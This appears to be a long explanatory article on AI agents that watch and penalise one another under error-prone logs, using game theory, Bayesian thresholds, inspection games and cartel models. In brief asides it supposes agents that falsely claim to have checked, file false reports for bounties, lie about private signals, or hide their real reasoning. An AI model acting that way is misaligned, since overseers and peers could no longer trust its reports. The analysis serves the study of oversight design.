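# How AI agents that monitor and penalise one another behave under imperfect detection of violations

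## What imperfect detection means when agents police one another

AI agents are programs, usually built around a language model, that pursue a goal over many steps with little human supervision. When several of them share a platform or a resource, one way to keep order is to have them watch one another and penalise or report those that break a rule. The practical reason Ye and Steinhardt (2026) give for this in *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* is that assigning a trusted monitor to every agent scales badly once many parties deploy their own agents. Economists have long studied the same arrangement among people, which they call peer punishment. In most of their experiments, everyone sees accurately what everyone else did, as van Miltenburg, Przepiorka and Buskens (2017) point out in *Consensual punishment does not promote cooperation in the six-person prisoner's dilemma game*. Agents that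 work from logs and messages may have less accurate evidence, and so sometimes suspect an agent that kept the rule or miss one that broke it.

### Four agents and a faulty log

Suppose four AI agents, A to D, share a pool of 80 tokens, 20 from each. Tokens that stay in the pool pay for a common service. Each token spent on it yields 1.6 tokens of value, which the four agents split equally regardless of who left tokens in. They have agreed not to withdraw tokens for private use. The log, which is sometimes wrong, then shows that C withdrew its 20.

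If all four keep the agreement, the 80 tokens yield 128, or 32 each. If C withdraws 20, the remaining 60 yield 96, or 24 each, and C also keeps the 20 it took, for a total of 44. If everybody withdraws, everybody ends with 20. The experiment in *Towards a Biopsychological Understanding of Costly Punishment* used these payoffs with groups of four people.

Economists usually run the game in the other direction. Players start with the tokens in hand and choose how many to put in, and the result is the public goods game. Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, who had groups of seven AI agents play it, describe contributing to a common good as the inverse of extracting from one. Agent i's payoff is

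(e − cᵢ) + α(c₁ + … + c_N)/N

where e is the starting sum, cᵢ is what agent i contributes, N is the size of the group and α is the multiplier, which lies between 1 and N. With α = 1.6 and N = 4, a contributed token brings its owner back only 0.4, so keeping it always pays better, yet it brings the group 1.6. The equivalence holds for a simple pool like this one. A stock that regrows is harsher: in the simulated fishery that Ye and Steinhardt use, overharvesting can collapse the fish population for every agent.

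Many experiments add a punishment stage. After seeing the contributions, each player may pay 1 token to remove 3 from another player. *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments* (Fehr and Gächter, 1999) was an early report that people pay to punish even when it brings them no material benefit.

In the pool example, C gained 12 tokens by withdrawing, so four punishment tokens from the others cancel the gain and a fifth turns it into a loss. Suppose A, B and D spend 2 each. C drops from 44 to 26, and each punisher from 24 to 22. If the log was wrong and C had not withdrawn, the same punishment takes C from 32 to 14 and each punisher from 32 to 30. The punishment destroys 24 tokens in both cases, but in the second C had broken no rule. If C expects the penalty whatever it does, breaking the rule leaves it 12 tokens better off (26 against 14), the same advantage it had without punishment.

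In this example, the agents would know the log was wrong if they saw a payout of 32 instead of 24. Ambrus and Greiner avoided this problem in *Imperfect public monitoring with costly punishment* by not showing players their actual earnings until the end of the experiment.

### Error rates, and who sees the evidence

An agent is compliant if it kept the rule in the round in question, whatever the evidence suggests. A false positive is a report or penalty against a compliant agent, and the false positive rate is the chance that a compliant agent receives one. A false negative occurs when nobody reports or penalises a violator, and the false negative rate is the chance that a violator escapes both. In Ambrus and Greiner's experiment, a contributor had a 10% chance of appearing in the record as a non-contributor, while non-contributors always appeared correctly. Van Miltenburg and colleagues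 included errors in both directions, at 20% each.

These rates can differ between the evidence and the penalty. If a log wrongly lists 10% of compliant agents as violators and their peers ignore half of those entries, the false positive rate is 10% for the log and 5% for penalties. The false positive rate also differs from the share of accusations that are false. If all four agents comply, every accusation is false, even if the false positive rate is only 10%. The rate also depends on whether violations are counted by agent or by round. Ye and Steinhardt class an agent as a violator if it broke any norm at any point in a 15-round simulation. An agent that broke a norm only in round 3 therefore does not count as a false positive when a baseless report removes it in round 10, but it would if violations were counted by round.

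Punishing an agent that cooperated is often called antisocial punishment, whether the punishment was mistaken or deliberate. Van Miltenburg and colleagues use the term only for deliberate cases, a distinction that seems useful because better evidence would prevent only the mistakes.

Under imperfect monitoring, agents see a signal that depends on what the others did but does not reveal it with certainty. The monitoring is public if all agents see the same signal and private if each sees its own. Mailath and Morris (2005) formalise both cases in *Coordination Failure in Repeated Games with Almost-Public Monitoring*. Under public monitoring, a combination of actions *a* produces a signal *y* with probability ρ(*y*|*a*), and all agents observe *y*. Under private monitoring, *a* produces a list of signals ω, one per agent, with probability π(ω|*a*), and agent i observes only ωᵢ.

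All four agents read the same public log, so an error in it misleads them all in the same way. If each agent instead relied on its own observations of the pool, A might see C withdraw while B did not. If A then punished C, B would take this for an attack on a compliant agent. Kandori (2001), in *Introduction to Repeated Games with Private Monitoring*, traces the mathematical difficulty of such games to this lack of common information. Mailath and Morris show that even a slight move from public to private monitoring can matter. Strategies that depend only on the last few signals survive it, but strategies in which one early signal can shape play indefinitely generally do not. They see communication as a way to restore coordination, but *Applications of Repeated Games in Wireless Networks* (2015) notes that players who are asked to reveal their private signals can lie when it benefits them.

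Researchers do not always use the terms public and private monitoring consistently. Van Miltenburg and colleagues call their set-up noisy public monitoring, but by the definitions above it is private, because each observer has a separate 20% chance of seeing a given player's choice wrongly. On average, one of the five others misperceives each choice.

### Three kinds of doubt

An agent that reads "C withdrew 20 tokens" may doubt whether any violation occurred, because the log may have recorded a failed request as a completed one. Van Miltenburg and colleagues describe similar errors in an office, where one colleague's contribution looks small because the work behind it took place out of sight, while another who did very little passes for diligent because nobody else understands their field. The noisy public goods experiments deal almost entirely with this kind of doubt. Their rule is clear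 and each record belongs to a known player, so only the record's accuracy is uncertain.

The case is different if the balance shows that 20 tokens are missing and the only uncertainty is who took them, because punishing the wrong agent then produces two errors. If D took the tokens and the group punishes C, the group has made a false positive about C and a false negative about D, and D has good reason not to correct the mistake.

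There can also be doubt about whether an act breaks the rule. Suppose C did withdraw 20 tokens, but to repair the common service. A better log would not settle whether that counts as private use. In Ye and Steinhardt's fishery, the agents see every harvest by every other agent, so there is little doubt about the act or who did it. But the norms, which the researchers adapted from a United Nations code of conduct for fisheries, ask for things like sustainable practices, and somebody has to judge what counts. The language model that serves as judge in these simulations can answer "no violation", "uncertain" or "clear violation", and the results count only the last as a violation. When the researchers checked it against a more expensive judge, the two agreed on 81–89% of agents, depending on the environment. There is therefore some doubt of this kind even in the judgments used to measure errors.

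A second independent reading of the pool would help when agents doubt whether a violation occurred, and better attribution would help when they doubt who committed it. Where the rule is vague, only a clearer rule or an accepted arbiter helps. An experiment that adds random noise to a record is weak evidence of how agents behave when they disagree over what the rule means.

### Who gathers evidence, who decides, what penalty follows

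Any system of sanctions must settle who gathers the evidence, who judges it and what penalty follows. *An Agent-Centric Perspective on Norm Enforcement and Sanctions* (2024) divides the work among software agents in nearly the same way, into a Detector, an Evaluator and an Executor. In its example of a bottle-filling plant, one agent measures how full each bottle is, weighs the reading against the norm and the valve's record, and then applies a sanction to the agent that controls the valve. For AI agents more broadly, *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (2026) treats what information is visible, how conflicts are settled and what follows a violation as matters for the hosting platform's rules.

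| Arrangement | Who gathers evidence | Who decides | Penalty | Where an agent can hold back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peer punishment | Each agent | Each agent for itself | Punisher pays 1, target loses 3 | By not paying |
| Reporting to a platform | The agents, sometimes with a check by the platform | The platform | Removal, or something milder | By not reporting |
| Majority vote | Each agent | The agents together | A deduction, if enough agents agree | By not voting for it |
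| Automatic fine | A log or other monitor | Nobody at the time; the rule's designer chose the trigger | A fixed sum | Nowhere, once the rule is in force |

In peer punishment, an agent sees the evidence and has discretion over whether to impose the penalty. A central punisher can have the same discretion. Fischer, Grechenig and Meier (2016), in *Monopolizing Sanctioning Power under Noise Eliminates Perverse Punishment*, compared peer punishment with a regime that gave the same power to a single player.

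When agents report one another, they supply the evidence and the platform decides whether to penalise. Ye and Steinhardt vary only how the platform treats a report. The evidence always comes from voluntary reports by peers, and the penalty is always removal, after which an agent earns nothing. In their simplest version, the platform removes every agent that is reported, so it makes no real decision. In another, it first sends the report to a small verifier model.

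Requiring agents to vote before punishing reduces false positives but increases false negatives. Van Miltenburg and colleagues calculate the effect for a group in which three members punish anyone who looks like a defector, and each has a 20% chance of seeing wrongly. If each decides alone, a cooperator has a 48.8% chance of being punished at least once. If punishment requires all three votes, that chance falls to 0.8%, but a defector's chance of escaping punishment rises from 0.8% to 48.8%. The protection for cooperators also depends on the observers making their mistakes independently, because agents that read the same faulty log will all vote for the same error.

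An automatic penalty applies whenever a preset trigger is met, without any agent choosing to impose it. *Institutional AI* (2026) argues for building such penalties into the system's rules, so that compliance becomes each agent's best response whatever its internal preferences. For the shared pool, any fine over 12 tokens would achieve this if the log were perfect. If the log is imperfect, agents who complied are fined at the log's false positive rate.

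The kind of penalty determines how much harm an error does and whether it can be reversed. A platform can refund a fine, but it cannot give a removed agent back the rounds it missed. The position paper *Multi-Agent AI Systems Need Institutional Design, Not Just Model-Level Alignment* separates sanctions from the functions that make them proportional and reversible. *Deliberative Curation* (2026) proposes a ladder of penalties for agents that maintain a shared knowledge base, from warnings through rate limits and suspended privileges to bans, and it handles malfunctioning agents separately from hostile ones. If an agent keeps no memory between sessions, a penalty can still contain the damage it does, but the agent will not learn from it.

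### Why an agent may not punish

Suppose the log lists C as a violator and no agent spends its own resources to punish it. This could reflect mercy or caution about the log, but there are several other possible explanations. It is restraint in the strict sense only if A withholds the penalty because C may be compliant.

A may be sure that C broke the rule but prefer to keep its token rather than spend it on punishment. Or A may want C punished but leave the expense to B and D, which is second-order free-riding. The game used by Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues creates this temptation by giving agents a separate budget for sanctions and letting them keep whatever they do not spend. The two motives can be distinguished when A is the only agent able to punish, because only the free-rider then has a reason to spend its token.

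If A is a language model, it may also have the log entry in its prompt and never conclude from it that C broke the agreement. It matters as much if A reads the log but ignores its error rate, because A will then punish as readily on weak evidence as on strong evidence.

Fear of retaliation is another possibility, since C may be able to strike back in the next round. Experimenters can limit this by hiding identities, and Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues reshuffle the agents' labels every round. Penalties for mistaken accusers create a similar fear. Under Ye and Steinhardt's Backfire mechanism, the platform removes any agent whose report the verifier rejects. An agent that cares only about its own survival might then report clear violations and keep quiet about doubtful ones, just as a restrained agent would.

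A low punishment rate alone therefore does not show restraint. It may not even show reluctance, because a group with few accusations has little to punish, so punishments per accusation is a better measure. A stronger test would give the same agents reliable and unreliable logs, hold constant what they give up to punish and the risk of reprisal, and check whether they punish less when the log is unreliable. Even a clear drop could be selfish, because a penalty that may hit the wrong agent is less useful to the agent imposing it.

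Separating motives that lead to the same behaviour requires a further change in the design. Weber, Weisel and Gächter (2018), in *Dispositional free riders do not free ride on punishment*, faced a similar problem with people, who might punish to hurt a free rider or to narrow the gap in earnings. They let some participants remove 3 units for each unit spent and others only 1, a rate at which punishing cannot narrow the gap. A similar test for restraint would make punishment free and limit the game to a single round, so that an agent has no cost to avoid and no future compliance to gain. Asking the agents for their reasons is easier, and Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues collect a justification with every decision, but Ye and Steinhardt caution that agents may not put their actual reasoning into words.

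## How strong the evidence must be before punishing pays

When the log lists agent C as a violator, agent A has to decide whether to punish. A needs to know how likely C is to be guilty, which depends on both the log's error rates and how common violations are.

Let the log list every violator and, by mistake, 10% of compliant agents. If a share v of all agents violate, the list contains a share v who are guilty and a share 0.1(1 − v) who are not. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence, divides the guilty on the list by everyone on it:

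P(guilty | accused) = v / (v + 0.1(1 − v))

The log lists every violator and 10% of compliant agents, however common violations are, but an accusation based on it is less likely to be right when violations are rarer. If half of 1,000 agents violate, the log lists 500 violators and 50 compliant agents, so an accusation is right about 91% of the time. If 10% violate, it lists 100 violators and 90 compliant agents, and an accusation is right about 53% of the time. If 2% violate, it lists 20 violators and 98 compliant agents, and an accusation is right about 17% of the time.

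The same rule is simpler to state in odds. The log is ten times as likely to list a violator as a compliant agent, so being listed multiplies an agent's odds of guilt by ten. Statisticians call this factor the likelihood ratio.

### The punisher's threshold

Let B be the benefit A gets from penalising a violator, H the harm A attaches to penalising a compliant agent, and c the cost of imposing the penalty. If the probability of guilt is p, punishing is worth pB − (1 − p)H − c to A, and doing nothing is worth zero. A should therefore punish when

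p > (H + c)/(B + H)

With B = H = 10 and c = 2, the threshold is 0.6. A punishes when half the agents violate, but not when 10% or 2% do. Below a violation rate of about 13%, an accusation from the same log is no longer enough for A to punish.

Even a purely selfish agent can have a positive H, because it loses something if the peer it wrongly punished cooperates less afterwards. Ambrus and Greiner found this drop in cooperation among people whose records had the same 10% error rate. But if A attaches no harm to punishing a compliant agent, its threshold falls to c/B, or 0.2.

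| Share of agents violating | Chance an accusation is right | Agent with H = 10 | Agent with H = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 91% | Punishes | Punishes |
| 10% | 53% | Holds back | Punishes |
| 2% | 17% | Holds back | Holds back |

These two agents behave differently only in the middle row. At a 2% violation rate, even the indifferent agent keeps its tokens rather than punish, because five in six punishments would fall on agents that had committed no violation. In an experiment run only at very low violation rates, an agent that is just saving tokens could therefore look like one that is trying not to punish the innocent.

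### What deters a violation

A potential violator looks at the same log from the other side. Let g be its gain from violating, F the penalty, d the chance that a violator receives the penalty and f the chance that a compliant agent does. Violating is worth g − dF and complying is worth −fF, so compliance pays at least as well when

F(d − f) ≥ g

False positives weaken deterrence because an agent that may be punished even when it complies has less to lose by violating. For example, an agent might gain 10 from a violation and face a penalty of 12, with peers who detect every violation and punish every accusation. If the false positive rate is 10%, violating raises the agent's expected penalty by 12 × 0.9 = 10.8, which is more than the gain, so the agent is deterred. At 20%, the increase is only 9.6, so the agent is better off violating even though every violation is punished.

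Leniency weakens deterrence too. If peers punish only a share s of accusations, d and f both shrink in proportion, and in the 10% case the condition becomes 10.8s ≥ 10. Peers must then punish at least about 93% of accusations, and an agent with a threshold of 0.6 would fall below that share as soon as violations became rare.

A larger penalty widens the margin. With a 20% false positive rate, a penalty of 12.5 would be enough, but compliant agents would pay part of the price. The smallest penalty that deters is g/(d − f), and a compliant agent receives it with probability f, so its expected loss per round is

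g/(d/f − 1)

A compliant agent loses an average of 1.1 per round to mistaken penalties when the false positive rate is 10%, 2.5 when it is 20%, and 10 when it is 50%, which equals the gain from the violation. This loss depends only on that gain and the likelihood ratio d/f, the detection rate divided by the false positive rate. For a given gain, reducing the loss therefore requires better evidence rather than a larger penalty.

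### Why full compliance undermines itself

Each of the following is plausible on its own:

1. The log sometimes accuses compliant agents.
2. Agents comply only if their peers punish nearly every accusation.
3. Each peer decides after seeing the accusation, and punishes only if the accused is probably guilty.
4. If all agents comply, every accusation is false.

Suppose everyone complies and everyone knows it. A reads in the log that C withdrew 20 tokens, correctly concludes that the log is wrong, and does nothing. But the other agents can work out that A will dismiss any accusation, including a true one. Each of them can therefore violate without risk, so full compliance cannot last among agents like these.

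The outcome that can last is a mixture, in which some agents violate and peers punish some accusations but not all. If about 13% of agents violate, the probability of guilt after an accusation is 0.6, the threshold at which peers do equally well whether or not they punish. If they then punish about 93% of accusations, the other agents do equally well whether or not they comply. Doubling the penalty to 24 does not reduce violations. Peers would need to punish only 46% of accusations to keep the balance, and the violation rate would stay at 13% because it depends on the punishment threshold and the log's accuracy. Cutting the false positive rate to 1% would lower the violation rate to about 1.5%.

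Friedman and Wickelgren (2006), in *Bayesian Juries and The Limits to Deterrence*, reach the same conclusion about criminal trials. In their model, jurors reason by Bayes' rule from imperfect evidence, and no penalty, however severe, can reduce crime below a certain level. Better evidence lowers that level, and so does requiring stronger evidence to bring a case, presumably because jurors then know that weak cases never reached them. Agents that must first choose whether to inspect the log face a related problem, since inspection is wasted effort when nobody violates.

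### Punishing peers who are known to be innocent

The classical solution is to drop the assumption that peers punish only the probably guilty. *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (Green and Porter, 1984) studies a cartel whose firms agree to restrict output to keep the price high. Each firm sees the market price but not what the others produce. The price falls if a firm overproduces, but also if demand is weak. The firms agree on a trigger price. Whenever the market price drops below it, every firm returns for a fixed time to the higher output it would choose without an agreement, and then the cartel resumes.

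In this equilibrium no firm ever cheats. Weak demand causes every price war, and the firms know this. They still take part because each firm does best by raising its output when the others raise theirs. Green and Porter also consider why the firms don't ignore low prices, given that no one cheats. If they ignored them, a firm could overproduce without risk, and no firm would gain by restricting output.

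The deterrence condition reappears here in another form. If m is a firm's profit per period under the cartel, w its profit during a price war, φ the chance that a normal period triggers one, T the number of periods from the trigger until the cartel resumes, and β the weight the firm puts on the next period relative to this one, then the firm's prospects are worth

w/(1 − β) + (m − w)/(1 − β + (β − β^T)φ)

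Overproducing raises both m and φ. At the equilibrium output, the extra profit from producing slightly more equals the expected loss from the extra risk of a war. In Green and Porter's example, prices are weekly, the chance of a trigger is 2.5% each week, and wars last ten weeks. Firms that comply perfectly would then have a war about once a year and spend a fifth of their time at war. Those figures are close to what Porter estimated for the American rail freight cartel of the 1880s.

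The firms can adjust how sensitive the trigger is and how long the war lasts. Levin (2006) explains in *Repeated Games II* that a lower trigger price means fewer wars but more temptation to cheat. Longer wars deter cheating better but waste more. Abreu, Pearce and Stacchetti (1986) found in *Optimal cartel equilibria with imperfect monitoring* that the best symmetric equilibria of this model can be very simple, with only two output levels and two regions of prices. In *Toward a Theory of Discounted Repeated Games with Imperfect Monitoring* (1990), they extended the result to a broad class of games, where under certain conditions an efficient equilibrium must always put the players' later payoffs at an extreme of what is achievable.

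The blog post *green porter model and aps1986* (2010) quotes Pearce's explanation, from a 1992 survey, that a milder punishment over a wider range of signals separates good from bad behaviour less well. In the running example, suppose a stricter reading of the log catches only half of all violators but lists just 1% of compliant agents. The penalty must rise from 11.1 to 20.4 to deter a gain of 10, yet a compliant agent's expected loss falls from 1.1 per round to 0.2. On this reckoning, it is better to ignore weak evidence and punish hard on strong evidence than to punish mildly on both. This assumes that a penalty can grow as needed, which is not true of removal from a platform.

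Players must also be willing to carry out their threats. Abreu and his co-authors therefore require every future that the players promise or threaten to be an equilibrium itself. They call a set of payoffs self-generating if promises and threats drawn from that set can support every payoff in it. Levin applies this to a noisy prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each cooperate or defect. Each player gets 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 2 and the other player gets −1. Both players see only whether the outcome is good or bad, and they cooperate after a good outcome and defect after a bad one.

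Suppose the outcome is good 90% of the time if both players cooperate, 30% if one defects and 10% if both do. Levin's formulas then give an equilibrium if each player values the next round at least 0.71 times as much as the current one. At 0.8, a pair that starts out cooperating can expect an average payoff of 0.78 per round, with later rounds counting for less. This is 0.22 less than they would get by always cooperating, because they punish false alarms.

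Some loss of this kind is unavoidable when every outcome is possible whatever the players do. Levin argues that to reach the best possible payoff exactly, the players' future would have to be equally good after every outcome, and then no outcome could deter anyone. But Fudenberg, Levine and Maskin (1994), in *The Folk Theorem with Imperfect Public Information*, show that sufficiently patient players can come close, provided that one player's violation leaves a different statistical trace from another's. A cartel that sees only the market price cannot tell which member cheated, so the punishment hurts all of them. If a log attributes a violation to C, the penalty can fall on C alone, and the others can even receive what C loses.

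All these schemes require agents to punish peers they believe to be innocent. Green and Porter defend this on the grounds that everyone understands what would happen to incentives if they didn't punish. That is a good reason for the group to want such a rule, but when a low price arrives, the firms would all do better to overlook it and enforce the rule from then on. They would have the same reason to overlook the next low price.

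AI agents that lose something by punishing have a stronger temptation not to punish than a firm in a price war, which is at least choosing its most profitable output. When A punishes a peer that did nothing wrong, it gives up c = 2 and inflicts a harm it values at 10, for a total loss of 12. Only benefits in later rounds can justify that loss. Suppose A watches one peer, and compliance ends for good the first time A ignores an accusation against that peer. If A punishes, it has a 10% chance of losing another 12 in each later round, or 1.2 on average. If A weights each round at 0.9 of the one before, all later rounds together count nine times as much as the current one. Punishing is therefore worthwhile when 9(G − 1.2) ≥ 12, where G is what the peer's compliance is worth to A per round, so G must be at least about 2.5.

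That figure is not demanding, but the calculation depends on A believing that a single failure to punish would end cooperation. For that to happen, the others must notice the failure and react to it. A shared public record helps, and Mailath and Morris describe constructing such incentives from public histories as straightforward. If A expects to be forgiven, it has no reason to punish. An automatic fine would avoid this problem.

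People do not readily settle into cooperative equilibria under noise. Evans and Sesmero (2022), in *Noisy Payoffs in an Infinitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, had pairs play a prisoner's dilemma with a 90% chance of another round after each one. In one version, random shocks moved each payoff by up to 24 points, so a cooperator who earned between 24 and 37 could not tell from that alone what the other player had done. Players cooperated less in this version than in the one without noise, where they mostly used tit-for-tat, which copies the other player's last move. With noise, more of them defected throughout, and those who did respond to the other player mostly chose unforgiving strategies. Players could punish only by defecting, which was also the selfish choice, so the results are better evidence about how noise weakens the threat of punishment than about whether people hold back to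 avoid punishing the innocent.

### Waiting for a second accusation

A could wait for more evidence before punishing C. If C appears on the log in two rounds and the errors are independent, the odds of guilt rise a hundredfold instead of tenfold. At a 2% violation rate, the probability of guilt is 17% after one appearance and about 67% after two, which is above the threshold of 0.6. The second appearance adds no evidence if the log would repeat the same mistake in both rounds.

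An agent that violates in both rounds gains 20 instead of 10. The penalty needed to deter it is slightly higher, at least 20.2, because a compliant agent also has a 1% chance of being penalised after two false entries. An agent that violates only in the first round is harder to deter, because it is penalised only if the log wrongly lists it in the second round, which happens 10% of the time. The penalty would have to be about 111 to deter it.

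A also needs more accusations before punishing when violations are rarer. If one agent in 1,000 violates, the probability of guilt is 9% after two accusations and 50% after three, so A needs a fourth. If A is certain that nobody violates, no number of accusations can justify punishing.

### Test-then-Punish

Before the game begins, the players in *Test-then-Punish* (Capitaine, Scheid and colleagues, 2026) adopt a rule to punish only after enough evidence has accumulated. The paper compares this rule to anti-doping enforcement, where officials track an athlete's blood values over time and impose sanctions once natural variation becomes an implausible explanation.

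The players agree on the probability of each action. For example, four agents might agree that each will draw on a shared reserve at random in 10% of rounds. Every agent sees each draw accurately but can't see the probability behind it, so two draws in a row might be cheating or chance. With a faulty log, the record of the act itself may be wrong, but in both cases a compliant agent looks bad 10% of the time.

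The agents keep a score for each member of the group, starting at 1. Every round they multiply it by the probability of the member's latest action, as estimated from its own past behaviour, divided by the probability of that action under the agreement. The estimate starts at one half for each of the two actions. The agreement sets the probability of drawing at 0.1, so an agent that draws in every round has its score multiplied by 0.5/0.1, then 0.67/0.1 and then 0.75/0.1, which takes it to 5, 33 and 250. A compliant agent's score does not grow on average, and by Ville's inequality the chance that it ever reaches x is at most 1/x, however long the game lasts.

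The group punishes when any agent's score reaches N/γ, which keeps the overall chance of a false alarm among N agents below γ. With four agents and γ = 5%, the threshold is 80, and the agent that always draws crosses it in the third round. Because the threshold does not rely on an assumption about how common violations are, it stays the same after a long spell of perfect compliance, whereas an agent that reasons by Bayes' rule then requires stronger evidence.

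The main theorem needs two things from a test. The chance that it ever triggers punishment while everyone complies must be at most γ, and it must catch any departure larger than a chosen size ε within a finite expected time τ. Smaller departures can go unpunished because they gain an agent at most ε. The agreed payoff u must also be at least b, the payoff under punishment, and the players must be patient enough:

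β^τ ≥ (M − (1 − γ)u)/(M − b)

M is the highest payoff an agent can get in a round, on a scale from 0 to 1. If these conditions hold, each agent's payoff lies between (1 − γ)u and u, and no agent can gain more than ε + γ by departing from the agreement in a way the test covers.

The patience condition is harder to meet when detection is slow. With M = 1, u = 0.7, b = 0.2 and γ = 5%, the right side is about 0.42. If detection takes three rounds, a weight of 0.75 on the next round is enough. An agent that draws in 20% of rounds instead of 10% is much harder to detect. Its score takes roughly 150 rounds to reach 80, which raises the required weight to 0.994. The general bound that Capitaine and colleagues prove allows for a much longer wait, 3,000 rounds or more in this case. Lowering γ protects compliant agents better but makes detection even slower.

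Capitaine and colleagues' guarantee of detection covers only agents that cheat at a constant rate. An agent could behave well for a long time, build up a score close to zero, and then cheat for many rounds before being detected. So they also offer a second version, which splits the game into batches, compares each agent's behaviour in a batch with the agreement, and then starts afresh. This version works against any pattern of cheating, but every batch brings a new chance of a false alarm, and the total risk is no longer capped at a chosen level. For four agents, two actions, batches of 500 rounds and a tolerance of 0.2, their formula caps the risk at about 0.07% per batch. If false alarms came that often, there would be about a 50% chance of at least one within 1,000 batches.

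An error does a lot of harm in either version, because punishment is permanent and all players switch to it together, whoever set off the alarm. The players must also be willing to carry out the punishment. As in the cartel, each player does best to punish if the others do, but in a group that complies fully, any alarm is false, and the members could all gain by agreeing to ignore it. Even a little doubt about the others' compliance would narrow the gap between the rule and what agents believe, though not always by enough. If one agent in 1,000 draws every round and the rest keep the agreement, the score triggers punishment after three straight draws, when the probability of guilt is only 50%, so an agent with a threshold of 0.6 would want to wait for a fourth.

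## Why agents check on one another less when violations are rare

In the examples so far, reading the log took agents no effort. But going through a peer's records or rerunning its code usually takes time and computing power that an agent could have spent on its own task. When nearly all agents comply, nearly all checks find no violation. Economists study this problem as the inspection game, in which one player chooses whether to break a rule and another, who cannot see that choice, decides whether to spend resources on checking.

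### The inspection game

As before, C gains 10 by violating and loses 12 if A penalises it. A gains 10 from penalising a violator and pays 2 to impose the penalty. A must now also pay 1 to read the log. If the log is accurate, the payoffs are:

| | A checks | A does not check |
|---|---|---|
| C violates | C gets −2, A gets 7 | C gets 10, A gets 0 |
| C complies | C gets 0, A gets −1 | Both get 0 |

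None of the four outcomes is stable. If A always checks, C does best to comply. A's checks then use resources but find nothing, so A does better to stop. C then gains by violating, which gives A a reason to check again.

The only equilibrium is a mixed one, in which both players choose at random, at rates that leave the other with nothing to gain by switching. Let m be the chance that A checks, v the chance that C violates and k the cost of a check. With g, F, B and c as before, C does equally well either way when g = mF, and A does when v(B − c) = k. This gives

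m = g/F = 10/12 ≈ 83%

v = k/(B − c) = 1/8 = 12.5%

C's gain and penalty determine how often A checks, and A's payoffs determine how often C violates.

Errors in the log raise both the violation rate and how often A checks. Suppose the log also lists 10% of compliant agents, and A values the harm of penalising one of them at 10. A check is then worth 8v − 1.2(1 − v) − 1 to A, where 1.2 is the 10% chance of a false entry times the 12 that A loses by acting on it. A checks 93% of the time, and the violation rate settles at 24%, compared with 13% when the same log was free to read.

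If A gave no weight to the harm of penalising compliant agents, violations would settle at about 15%, but A would still check 93% of the time. In equilibrium, a watcher that cares about this harm and one that is indifferent to it check equally often, and only the violation rates of the agents they watch differ. An experimenter could tell the watchers apart by using scripted violators to fix the violation rate. At 20%, the indifferent watcher gains from every check, while the one that cares about the harm would lose by checking, so it never looks at the log. Concern about penalising compliant agents can thus keep an agent from gathering any evidence, which an observer could easily mistake for laziness.

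### Heavier fines, fewer checks

Doubling the penalty to 24 in the game with the accurate log halves A's checking rate to 42%, but C still violates 12.5% of the time. The political scientist George Tsebelis made the same argument about crime, that heavier penalties lead police to enforce the law less often and leave the crime rate unchanged. *The Abuse of Probability in Political Analysis* (1989) contrasts a person deciding whether to carry an umbrella, who faces a fixed chance of rain, with a driver tempted to speed, who faces police with aims of their own. Tsebelis uses the term "Robinson Crusoe fallacy" for analysing the driver's choice as if the police were like the weather. *Penalty has no Impact on Crime* (1990) treats crime in general as a game between criminals and police. *Penalty and Crime* (1993) reports the same result from two further models, one with incomplete information on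 both sides and one with more strategies.

Franz Weissing and Elinor Ostrom studied a similar conflict between farmers who share an irrigation channel. In their game, which Li, Liu and Tu (2026) describe in *Mathematical Modeling of Common-Pool Resources*, an upstream farmer can take more water than allowed, and a downstream farmer waiting for a turn can pay to monitor. Here too, a heavier fine lowers the monitoring rate at which the upstream farmer is indifferent between stealing and not stealing. The model also allows for false negatives, because monitoring detects a theft only with some probability. If that probability falls from 100% to 50%, the equilibrium rates of theft and monitoring both double, as long as the monitoring rate was initially no more than 50%.

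The claim that raising fines does not affect violations holds only once the fine exceeds the violator's gain. In the example, C gains 10, so a fine of 8 would deter nobody, and raising it to 12 would cut the violation rate from 100% to 12.5%. *Is the Severity of the Penalty an Effective Deterrent?* (2016) objects that Tsebelis's result is misleading because the players' payoffs are not independent, and applies this argument to tax evasion. The payoffs could be linked, for example, if the inspector keeps the fine. If A's benefit from finding a violation were the fine itself, doubling the fine from 12 to 24 would reduce violations from 10% to about 4.5%.

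The argument also describes behaviour once it has settled, which may take time. Just after the fine doubles, A still checks 83% of the time, so C does best to comply. Violations return only after A notices that its checks find nothing and starts checking less often. A short trial could therefore make a heavy fine look more effective than it is.

### Paying agents to check

Rewarding monitors for the violations they find lowers the violation rate directly. If a bounty doubles A's net benefit from a find to 16, violations fall from 12.5% to 6.25%. No finite bounty eliminates violations, because a monitor paid only for finds earns nothing when everyone complies. Bounties also make false reports more tempting, and one response is to penalise inaccurate reports.

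A monitor that is harmed by violations may still have little reason to check for them. In the shared pool, A lost 8 tokens when C withdrew, but checking afterwards does not recover them, so the loss gives A no reason to check. A does have a reason if it can visibly commit to a checking rate before C chooses. If A commits to checking in just over 83% of rounds, C complies and A spends about 0.83 tokens per round on checks. In the mixed equilibrium, A loses 8 tokens in one round out of eight, an average of 1 per round, so the commitment is slightly better for A. But B and D benefit just as much without spending any tokens, so each agent has an incentive to leave the commitment to someone else. Li and colleagues note that the incentive to monitor collapses in larger groups, where the private benefits of monitoring are diluted.

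Another option is to pay monitors whether or not they find anything. In *Guards vs Vigilantes*, Breen and Tavoni compare resource users who punish over-exploiters themselves with guards funded by a tax on the users. In their evolutionary model, guards can sustain a state without over-exploiters under less restrictive conditions than users who do the punishing themselves. But guards can also stabilise a much worse state, in which all users over-exploit the resource and the guards punish them too little to change their behaviour.

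*Decentralised Norm Monitoring in Open Multi-Agent Systems* (Alechina, Halpern and colleagues, 2016) presents a payment scheme for software agents that post content on a shared site. An acceptable post is worth 1 to its author, and one that breaks the rules is worth κ > 1. The system discards a bad post if a monitor finds it, but doesn't fine the author, because agents could avoid fines by leaving and rejoining under another name. Posting costs a token, and monitors earn tokens only for finding bad posts.

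They prove that no equilibrium has perfect enforcement if agents choose whether to violate. If monitors caught every bad post, agents would submit only good ones, since a discarded post is worth nothing. Monitors would then have nothing to find and would stop checking to save effort. Even an agent that volunteered to monitor could claim to have checked without doing so. Bad posts would then get through, so agents would submit them.

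The result is different for accidental violations. If a fixed share of posts is bad because agents make mistakes, monitors always have something to find, and there is an equilibrium in which they check every post.

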